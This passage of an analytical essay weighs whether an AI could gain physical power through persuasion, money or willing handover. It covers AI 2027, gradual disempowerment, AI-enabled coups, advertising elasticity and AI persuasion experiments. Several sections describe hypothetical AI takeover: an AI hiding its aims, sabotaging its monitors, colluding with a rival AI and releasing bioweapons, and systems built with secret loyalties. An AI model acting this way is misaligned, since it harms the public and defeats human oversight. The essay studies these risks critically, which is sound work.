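But the routes are unlikely to be independent. Each requires the AI to outdo opponents who have their own AI systems, and to go unnoticed until it is too late. Suppose each of these shared conditions has an 80% chance of being met, and each route has three further steps of its own, also at 80% each. Any single route still has a 33% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is now about 57%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 64%, the chance that both shared conditions hold.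 A failed attempt on one route might also put people on their guard against the others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking a necessary step makes one route to catastrophe less dangerous, but that nobody can judge the overall risk without also looking at the other routes and the weaknesses they share.

### Stories that leave out the decisive step

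Ricón found far fewer detailed accounts of how an AI would defeat humanity than he expected. Researchers had written a lot about when advanced AI might arrive and why it might have the wrong goals. But he complains on his blog, Nintil, that they often just asserted that the AI would win, and explained its victory by advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or the ability to convince anyone of anything. In one scenario he quotes, a superintelligence discovers a pattern of buzzes and hums that makes anyone who hears it obey.

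If an AI can do that, it doesn't need a business plan. But nothing in the story explains why such a sound should exist, or how the AI would find it without trying it on people. More ordinary stories have a similar gap when they give the AI enormous skill at managing people with no explanation of how it learned.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could disprove. A theory that predicts only what future superintelligences will do, and nothing testable about earlier systems, can't be disproved in time to be useful. They compare the theory to theology, with its long chains of abstract reasoning about very powerful beings that nobody has observed. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

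Barnett and colleagues write mostly about whether AI systems would want to harm people, but they also discuss power, using the example of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can find and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that fixes that work on a weak AI may fail on a stronger one, and that people won't get a second chance once it can defeat them. On the commercial path, though, a drinks company has to become large before it becomes enormous, and that growth would be hard to hide.

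A commenter on the essay objected that some arguments about future AI have to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That is fair, since engineers can sometimes show that a bridge design is dangerous without building the bridge, but they rely on extensive knowledge of steel and gravity. The claim that a clever enough AI could persuade an owner to give up a factory depends on facts about owners, which researchers can at least begin to study with existing AI systems.

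### Whether the chess analogy holds

Yudkowsky and Soares use their chess comparison to argue that they can predict the loser without describing the moves. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book, Quirk praises a similar example about a lottery ticket. Nobody knows how you will pick your numbers or which ones will come up, but anyone can predict that you won't win.

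Nobody has seen a superintelligence try to acquire a steelworks, so we lack the grounds for predictions about AI and factories that we have for lotteries and chess. We know the odds of a lottery because we can count the possible combinations, and we trust chess programs to win because they have repeatedly beaten people under the same rules.

Understanding AI adds that chess players can see the whole board, and that the simple rules let a program look many moves ahead. A reader of Lee's earlier article pointed out that AI also plays StarCraft, a war game with hidden information, better than almost all humans. So hidden information alone wouldn't protect us. But StarCraft has fixed rules and a program can practise it over and over, whereas an AI couldn't practise buying up a country's industry without people noticing.

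Starting resources matter too. A chess program with only a king couldn't win however well it played, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. With a few more pieces it might beat a beginner, and with a full set it would beat anyone. The drinks company's AI starts with some resources, but nobody knows how much it would need to reshape the physical world.

Lee also thinks a human could avoid losing to a chess program by running another copy and playing its moves. He expects rival companies to release similar systems within months of the first superhuman AI, so people could ask the second-best AI for help against the best one. This is a strong argument against a single AI quietly outwitting everyone, but it only works if people can trust the AI advising them. Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can't make AI follow human wishes predictably, and the second-best AI would have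 the same problem. He replies that people can already change a model's behavior by retraining it or giving it different instructions, and will probably still be able to.

In a more ambitious version of the analogy, people can't even imagine what a superintelligence would do, just as someone in the tenth century listing ways to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning. Ricón answers on Nintil that this example works because people then didn't know the relevant physics, whereas we know the laws of physics fairly well. He thinks we can predict the main things an AI would try, such as getting resources, protecting itself, hacking, bribing and impersonating people. Later, it would need to give orders to humans and perhaps build robots. If he is right, defenders should be able to say roughly how each step would work, even if they can't predict the details.

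### Evidence of harm and evidence of permanent control

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that testing these stories in stages is more useful than accepting or rejecting them whole. They ask for separate evidence that something could go wrong, that the harm could spread, that safeguards would fail, and that people couldn't recover afterwards. Evidence for an early stage doesn't establish the later ones.

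Suppose investigators find that the drinks company's AI has tricked a supplier into sending it dangerous chemicals. That would be strong evidence that an AI can obtain physical things by deception, and a good reason to look for other cases. But the supplier could cancel the contract and the police could seize the chemicals. To show that the AI could gain permanent control, the investigators would also have to explain why suppliers, police, courts and governments would all fail to stop it, and why nobody could reverse the result years later.

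This standard doesn't always favour the sceptics. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, because a fairly limited system can have great influence if many organisations depend on it. People could also lose control permanently without any dramatic attack, by gradually handing over so many decisions that they no longer had the knowledge or institutions to take them back. Handing over a decision is evidence of such a loss only if people could no longer reverse it in practice.

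### The AI's own control problem

The economist Gans (2018) argues for optimism in *AI and the paperclip problem*, using a model in which stronger people take what they want from weaker ones instead of trading with them. In this model, an AI that wants more paperclips can spend its resources on getting better at making them or on gaining power over others. Only the second threatens humans, because it would let the AI take their resources and stop them from switching it off.

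Gans assumes that an AI improves itself by rewriting its code, which in effect creates a new AI. To become powerful, an AI built to make paperclips would have to switch on a system devoted to acquiring power, and that system would be stronger than its creator. The paperclip AI might be unable to control it, just as humans worry that they couldn't control a superintelligence. If the paperclip AI understood the danger, it would leave the system switched off and go on making paperclips with the power it had.

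Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can gain new abilities without creating a successor, or is certain that it can control one. An AI might also take the risk if it expected people to switch it off anyway. And the commercial path doesn't obviously require a more powerful AI. The drinks company's AI could buy a factory and hire a manager, as a human owner would. The manager might be disloyal, but people run large organisations despite that problem.

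Gans's argument applies best to an AI that has an ordinary goal and starts seeking power only as a means to it. It doesn't apply when a person deliberately builds an AI to acquire power, which Gans considers the greater risk.

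## The case that people would hand over physical power without being tricked

The arguments so far are mostly about an AI that has to get factories from people who would rather keep them. Some people instead expect companies and governments to willingly put AI in charge of factories, power grids and weapons, to save money or keep up with rivals.

Suppose the drinks company's AI schedules deliveries better than any manager. The company lets it choose suppliers, then run the bottling plants, then decide where to build the next one. Each of the company's decisions makes sense by itself, and a rival that keeps a manager at every stage pays more per bottle. After ten years the AI decides what the plants do, though it never tried to acquire them.

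### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how this could go badly wrong. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect them for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason matters more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been able to do without people.

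In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by making things for other people, then spend it on what they want. If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way people get money. Unless governments redistribute a great deal, people then also lose much of their influence over what companies produce.

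Governments would change too. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed its people less for all three at once. Even dictators need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, while automated forces might not be able to refuse.

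People could hand over physical power without any AI planning it, because companies that insist on close human oversight would be slower than their competitors, and governments would worry about falling behind other countries. People would also stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to manage without AI later.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of all spending falls from 100% to 20%. They can buy twice as much as before, but AI systems direct the other 80% of spending. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

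*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that bargaining with an AI secures what people need only while the share of resources they need is smaller than what the AI would lose by doing without them plus what it would lose by fighting them. Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and the AI would lose 3% by doing without them and 4% in a conflict. The total loss is 7%, so bargaining secures their 5%. If the AI stops needing them, it would lose only the 4%, which is less than they need. Economic growth helps by shrinking the share people need, but an AI that competes with them for land and energy can still leave them worse off.

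Labour's share has also stayed at roughly 60% through more than a century of new machines, which gives some reason to doubt the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex work, whereas AI may do the complex work as well. Their argument depends on that prediction, because companies and governments will go on needing people if enough jobs remain that AI can't do.

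### A robot economy with official permission

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which governments and investors build factories for an AI. They wrote it as a serious forecast, though they stress that their uncertainty grows considerably after 2026.

In one of the story's two endings, an American company has a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. By mid-2028 the AI still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always take its advice. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI plan production. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs work in the zones for very high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality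 glasses as they build the factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month.

This AI gets land, money and workers because powerful people expect to benefit, so it can build without first dominating a consumer market. By 2030 the robots have filled the zones, and the AI easily gets permission to expand into places where people live. A few months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

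Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid relying on superhuman persuasion in their scenario. They aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and they think the scenario would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

But the AI in the story does trick people. It hides its aims and sabotages the systems that monitor it, and the American and Chinese AIs later arrange a fake peace deal. Even if the AI were honest, people would probably still build the factories. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025) reports that one of the forecasters could imagine nearby zones full of extremely efficient robot factories even if people kept AI under control. The deception matters most for what happens once the factories exist. So the story better supports the claim that people would willingly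 build them than the claim that people would willingly give up control.

### Acting without a body

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, asks readers to imagine a country inside a data centre with 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the best counterargument is that it has no physical body.

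He answers that the AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build its own robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, since people already do plenty for someone they have never met.

An AI could take over self-driving cars only if companies had already put them on the roads and connected them to a network, so this answer partly depends on people automating things for their own reasons. It is true that a builder may never meet the client, but the builder still relies on a contract and a bank, and will probably stop work if the payments stop. An AI could therefore get a factory built from a distance, but it would need something more to keep the factory running against people's wishes.

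Amodei considers it a real risk that AI systems will seek power, because their behaviour is hard to predict and control, but he rejects the view that they inevitably will. He also accepts that how quickly the physical world responds may limit how fast they can act.

### When a few people direct the AI

Handing physical power to an AI may also mean handing it to whoever gives the AI its orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group can seize power with far fewer helpers.

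A head of state might replace reluctant staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might secretly build loyalty to themselves into a system that the army later buys. A company might keep its best models to itself, which would give its leaders better help with strategy and hacking than anyone trying to stop them has. In each case the AI does what somebody wants, so making AI obedient would not solve the problem.

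The other ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. The superintelligence serves a committee of company leaders and government officials who, luckily for the public, use their power in ways that are largely good for the world. Governments could try to keep control of AI by controlling chips and data centres, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that this gives the power to whoever controls the chips. The drinks company's owners might never lose control of their factories, even if everyone else lost the ability to stop them.

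### What it shares with the other two positions

People who expect a willing handover agree with Bostrom and Bengio that an AI could get physical things done without a body, and that people might never regain control. They also expect human workers to build much of what later replaces them. Unlike Bostrom and Bengio, they think the AI may not need a secret plan or unusual charm.

This case is also compatible with much of what the sceptics say. Factories may take years to build, a clever argument may not persuade a finance minister, and perhaps no single AI will ever outwit everybody else. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, companies might still hand over a little more control each year. The two sides disagree about whether a slow process is safe.

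### What might keep people in charge

Owners have good reasons to keep control. The drinks company wants plants that make drinks. If its AI diverted electricity to some purpose of its own, the company's costs would rise and it would lose customers to a competitor with a more obedient system. Competition therefore discourages some kinds of delegation, even though it encourages others.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to check. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't guarantee power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owners can lose power, but the aristocracy lost it to other people. Even if today's owners kept control, that would not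 protect people who own very little.

Regulation could protect more people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of corporation for AI agents. To the objection that such companies might accumulate much of the economy's wealth, it replies that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that people would still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues support limits on what AI can own and decide, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such limits may fall behind those that don't. Redistribution also makes people depend on the state while the state stops depending on their taxes.

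Countries could reduce the pressure by agreeing to hold back together. For weapons, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. This would give rivals a reason to watch one another, but they would still need a way to check that humans were in control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that people would put up with a gradual loss of power. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United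 States to take different paths, so the handover could stall or reverse in some places.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but they might not win. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it, and thinks this could cause serious social conflict.

A slow handover would at least leave time to change course. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without directly controlling AI systems.

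*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that each decision made without people weakens their ability to make the next one. They keep their votes and formal authority, but eventually lack the expertise to challenge what AI decides. If the drinks company dismissed its forty plant operators, it could probably rehire them a month later. After fifteen years, many would have retired and nobody would have trained replacements. The company could still legally switch off the AI, but it could no longer make drinks without it. It could avoid this by having people run one plant, but that would cost money every year and might look wasteful until the company needed it.

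### Where the three positions part

The three positions disagree on five points.

| | Persuasion and money are enough | The path is speculative | People would hand over power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What advertising wins | Money that an AI can turn into other kinds of power | Sales, which competitors can win back | Less than being useful to companies and governments |
| What persuasion gets people to do | Give up valuable assets or help with plans they don't understand | Much less once they have a lot to lose | Approve things they already had reasons to want |
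| What money builds | Factories and better technology, quickly | Only what suppliers, permits and testing allow | A great deal, because investors and governments pay for it |
| Who does the work | People the AI hires or deceives, then robots | People, for a long time, and they can refuse | People at first, then robots that companies buy to cut costs |
| Who keeps control | The AI, once it can manage without human helpers | Owners, courts and governments | AI systems or the few people who direct them, whatever the law says |

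## How far advertising can win a market

Companies have spent enormous sums on advertising, so economists can check what it usually achieves. They often measure it by *advertising elasticity*, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, the drinks company would sell 0.1% more if it advertised 1% more.

### What more advertising buys

For well-known household brands, the true figure is usually much lower than 0.1. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 established American brands of packaged goods, using sales from 12,671 shops and television data from 2010 to 2014. Companies tend to advertise where and when they already expect to sell a lot, which makes advertising look more effective than it is. To correct for this, the economists studied each brand separately and controlled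 for seasonal patterns, national trends and lasting differences between shops. Much of the remaining variation in advertising came from the way stations sell airtime. A company that can't get a slot in Denver this week may buy one next week instead, for reasons unrelated to demand there.

The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results barely changed when the economists compared shops on either side of the boundary between two television markets.

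These figures include later purchases as well as immediate ones, yet most of the advertising lost money. If a manufacturer keeps 30 cents of each retail dollar after production costs, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on advertising in a typical week. Only 12% of brands made a profit on that spending. About a third did better with their whole advertising schedule than with no advertising, although for most brands the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

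More brands pass the second test because advertising has diminishing returns. The people who are easiest to persuade respond first, and a viewer who has seen nine commercials learns little from a tenth. A company can therefore gain from advertising overall and still lose money on the last million dollars it spends.

If the elasticity *e* stays constant, sales are proportional to *A* raised to the power *e*, where *A* is the amount of advertising. The value of *e* determines how quickly the gains shrink as advertising increases.

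| Elasticity | Extra sales from doubling advertising | Advertising needed for 10% more sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | Nearly 14,000 times as much |
| 0.014 (median television brand) | 1.0% | About 900 times as much |
| 0.023 (mean television brand) | 1.6% | About 63 times as much |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | About 2.6 times as much |

Suppose the drinks company spends 2.8% of its $10 billion in sales on advertising, the median share among the 288 brands, or $280 million a year. At an elasticity of 0.01, it would have to spend almost $4 trillion a year to sell 10% more. Nobody has measured advertising near that scale, so this figure illustrates the formula and is not a forecast.

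The company would run out of profitable advertising long before then. Raising its budget by 1% costs $2.8 million and, at an elasticity of 0.01, brings in $1 million of extra sales. If the company keeps 30 cents of each dollar after production costs, that leaves $300,000. The company would need an elasticity of just over 0.09 to break even on the increase.

Rivals can cancel part of what a company gains from advertising. If two drinks companies both double their advertising, each may just keep customers it would otherwise have lost to the other, and both may pay more for airtime as they bid against each other. But a rival's commercial can also raise a company's sales by reminding people that they want a drink. Shapiro and colleagues found that advertising by a brand's top competitor had a median effect close to zero on the brand's sales, with a wide spread in both directions. So cancellation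 is a risk in particular markets, and the size of the loss is hard to predict.

### What a better persuader would change

The table assumes people will keep responding to advertising as they do now. An AI could improve each advertisement, but how much this would help depends on the kind of improvement.

Suppose every advertisement the AI writes is as effective as two ordinary ones. This is equivalent to doubling the advertising budget, so at an elasticity of 0.01 it raises sales by only 0.7%. The company can save a lot of money by getting its old results for half the price, but it won't win the market this way.

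An AI that raised the elasticity itself would be far more powerful. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling advertising would raise sales by 41%. Such an AI would have to persuade people whom more of the usual advertising would never move, perhaps by finding a different argument for each. The television data can't rule this out, because they come from advertisements that people wrote for mass audiences. Shapiro and colleagues say that better targeting, scheduling or content might make advertising profitable.

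### Why the AI would struggle to learn what works

The drinks company's AI was supposed to test thousands of advertisements a day and learn which customers respond to each one. It could easily count clicks, but they can be misleading.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to display its links. Advertising on searches that included eBay's name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who searches for "eBay shoes" is probably on the way to eBay already, so a paid link can appear to have made a sale that would have happened anyway. On other searches, the advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases didn't change, and eBay lost money on average.

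Measuring sales instead of clicks avoids this mistake, but advertising's effect on sales is hard to measure precisely. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together cost $2.8 million. Most reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company often couldn't tell a very good campaign from a waste of money.

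The reason is that individual purchases vary enormously. An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), gives a typical retail case. A campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise average sales by 35 cents per person. But people spend $7 on average with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a great deal. If the campaign did earn that return, a test on 200,000 people would still fail to detect an effect about three times out of four. A test on two million would usually detect one.

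Choosing between two decent advertisements is harder still. In the same example, a campaign that breaks even brings in 28 cents per person, only seven cents less than one that earns a 25% return. By the draft's formula, comparing them reliably would take about 20 million people per version. Testing a thousand versions would take 20 billion people, more than twice the world's population.

The AI could discard bad versions early and use what it knows about people to avoid testing most of them. It would also learn faster about small firms and new products, where the effects may be larger relative to the noise. But for a big, familiar brand, it couldn't gain a superhuman understanding of customers just by running more tests. It would need to understand them well beforehand, and would still struggle to check whether it was right.

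### What AI has added so far

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven randomised trials at one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers, with detailed sales data for five. The trials ran from September 2023 to June 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Prices stayed the same for both groups.

| What the AI did | What the comparison group got | Change in sales |
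|---|---|---|
| Answered shoppers' questions before they bought | An automatic notice that no help was available | 16.3% increase |
| Interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | 2.9% increase |
| Wrote product descriptions | Descriptions by people, or none | 2.1% increase |
| Wrote notifications for shoppers' phones | Standard messages by people | 1.6% increase, could be chance |
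| Rewrote the titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | 4.5% decrease, could be chance |

The two uses of AI that most resemble traditional advertising had the least success. The retailer's staff had written about 2,000 different phone notifications, and the AI produced nearly 2.7 million. About 40% of the people in the AI group received one of its messages. Slightly more people in the AI group bought something, but researchers couldn't tell whether total sales had risen, even with 13.7 million shoppers in the trial.

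The AI's Google titles attracted fewer views and clicks than the originals. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which had no specific training for this kind of advertising, left out words that shoppers search for. A better model could probably avoid that mistake, so the result is weak evidence about what AI advertising can eventually do.

The chatbot's 16.3% gain is much larger, but it was measured against giving shoppers no help, and the trial covered only the 44,614 shoppers who had asked for help. The chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Shoppers who had the chatbot with people as backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

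Much of the benefit may have come from giving shoppers useful information, though the trials can't separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. Shoppers became more likely to buy, but those who bought didn't spend noticeably more, return more products or leave worse ratings. Fang and colleagues put the gain at about $5 per customer per year across the four uses with positive estimates. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two others consulted for it, so similar trials elsewhere would be useful.

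Advertisers can already give Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ a budget, a goal and some material, and the software chooses much of the audience, placement and bidding. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and said that they would be separate from the answers and would not influence them. A chatbot that recommended the drinks company's products in its answers would be more like the retailer's sales assistant than a television commercial, and might persuade more people, at least until they learned that somebody was paying for the advice.

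But the drinks company's rivals can buy the same tools. If every company's ads improve equally, the main winners may be customers, who find what they want more easily, and the platforms that sell ad space. Fang and colleagues warn that competition may offset the gains once the whole industry uses AI. To keep an advantage, the drinks company would need a persuasive AI that its rivals couldn't rent or copy.

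### What makes companies dominant

Cutting prices wins customers more effectively than advertising does. Among the television brands, the median price elasticity was about −1.6, so a brand that cut its price by roughly 6% would sell 10% more if rivals kept their prices the same. The median brand would have to advertise about 900 times as much to get the same increase. But price cuts are expensive too. A manufacturer that used to make 30 cents on each dollar of sales would make about 24 cents on the same goods, and its total profit would fall by around 12% despite the extra sales. A company can win a market this way only if it has lower costs than its rivals or enough money to outlast them.

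A much better product can also win a market, as can *distribution*, the means of getting goods to buyers. People can't buy a drink that the local shop doesn't stock, however good its commercials are. Some products have *network effects*, meaning they become more useful as more people use them. Someone may keep a messaging app they dislike because all their friends use it, but brands of lemonade don't have this effect. Default settings also matter because many people never change them, and Google paid heavily to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

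Advertising can reinforce these advantages. One theory, which Shapiro and colleagues trace to the economist John Sutton, is that heavy advertising keeps new competitors out. A national campaign costs about the same whether a company sells a million bottles or a billion, so a large company pays much less per bottle. A newcomer would have to match the campaign before it had the sales to pay for it. But this expense deters newcomers only if advertising has a real and lasting effect on demand, and the low elasticities suggest that the effect is small for many established brands.

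It is hard to find a company that became dominant mainly through advertising. Coca-Cola is an obvious candidate, but it also built a huge network of bottlers and got its drinks into shops and restaurants almost everywhere. De Beers, the diamond company, ran one of the most successful advertising campaigns of the twentieth century and persuaded many Americans that an engagement ring needed a diamond. The campaign increased demand for all diamonds, including its competitors', but De Beers dominated the trade because it controlled most of the supply.

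Advertising may also become less useful as a company approaches dominance. At eBay it worked on new and infrequent customers, and the AI tools in Fang and colleagues' trials helped less experienced shoppers most. Shapiro and colleagues caution that their low figures may not apply to new products. In each case, advertising seems to work better on people who don't yet know the product well, and a company that already sells to most of the country has few such people left to reach.

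### What would count as a breakthrough

Suppose the drinks company has 20% of its market and wants 80%. If the market stays the same size, the company has to quadruple its sales. At an elasticity of 0.1, about seven times the television median, that would take roughly a million times its current advertising. At 0.5 it would take 16 times as much, which a rich company might conceivably afford. So an AI that raised a familiar product's elasticity from about 0.01 to 0.05 would be a remarkable marketing tool, but it would leave the market largely unchanged. An elasticity of around 0.5 over a wide range of spending would be a major change from past advertising.

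Convincing evidence would have to come from a randomised trial that measured purchases instead of clicks, with price, product and distribution unchanged. The comparison group should see good advertisements made by people, not an automatic apology, which is too easy to beat. The gain would also have to last for a year or more, after the novelty had worn off and rivals had started using AI too. Even then, the company would have shown only that it could win customers. It would dominate the market if they stayed when it raised its prices.

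## How far AI persuasion moves people to costly action

It helps to sort what people might do for a persuasive AI by how much they would give up, from switching to a different lemonade to signing over a factory.

| What the person does | What it costs them | What the drinks company's AI might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a stated opinion | Almost nothing | A friendlier answer in a survey about a new plant |
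| Does something cheap | A few minutes or a little money | Sales, signatures, small donations |
| Does something costly | A large sum, a job, a risk of prosecution | An official who ignores a safety rule, an owner who sells far too cheaply |
| Repeatedly acts against their own interest | The same losses again and again, with time to think in between | Staff who keep running a plant for the AI after the owners tell them to stop |

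A company can get most of what it needs from people by paying for it. A builder who receives the full price for a plant loses nothing, so an AI needs no unusual skill at persuasion to hire one. Persuading people to make sacrifices matters when the AI has no money, or needs something that few people will sell, such as silence about a crime. Most experiments have measured opinions and acts that require little sacrifice.

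### Changing what people say they think

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a study in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, ended up almost 12 points closer to its position on a 100-point scale than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

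The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts. Telling them to provide information made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model details about the person added less than half a point on average, which weakens the case that an AI could win a market by tailoring its argument to each customer.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. If that pattern continued, another eight points would take about 100,000 times as much. Training a model specifically to persuade took less computing power. One small model trained this way was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, so a company's rivals might not need the best AI to counter its persuasion.

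The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth. More likely, a model pushed to make more and more factual claims runs short of true ones.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports similar experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. But the participants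 knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The chatbots' factual claims were also less reliable when they supported right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

Stated preferences are weak evidence of behaviour, since a voter can tell a researcher one thing and vote another way. They also don't show whether a skilled person could have persuaded voters just as well as the AI.

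### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against unusually persuasive people. In three of their four experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

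| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three weeks of elimination rounds against over 1,000 others | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
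| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

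The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This let it make around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced the AI to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The accuracy of the claims mattered little, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

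So these experiments provide little evidence that AI has discovered a new way to influence people. It can produce arguments faster than a person can type. Saying 294 words aloud would take about two minutes, so an AI trying to buy a factory might lose much of its advantage in a spoken negotiation, but it would keep that advantage if it negotiated with thousands of owners by text.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people from these three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

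### Cheap acts and small sums

In the remaining experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then keep a real £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

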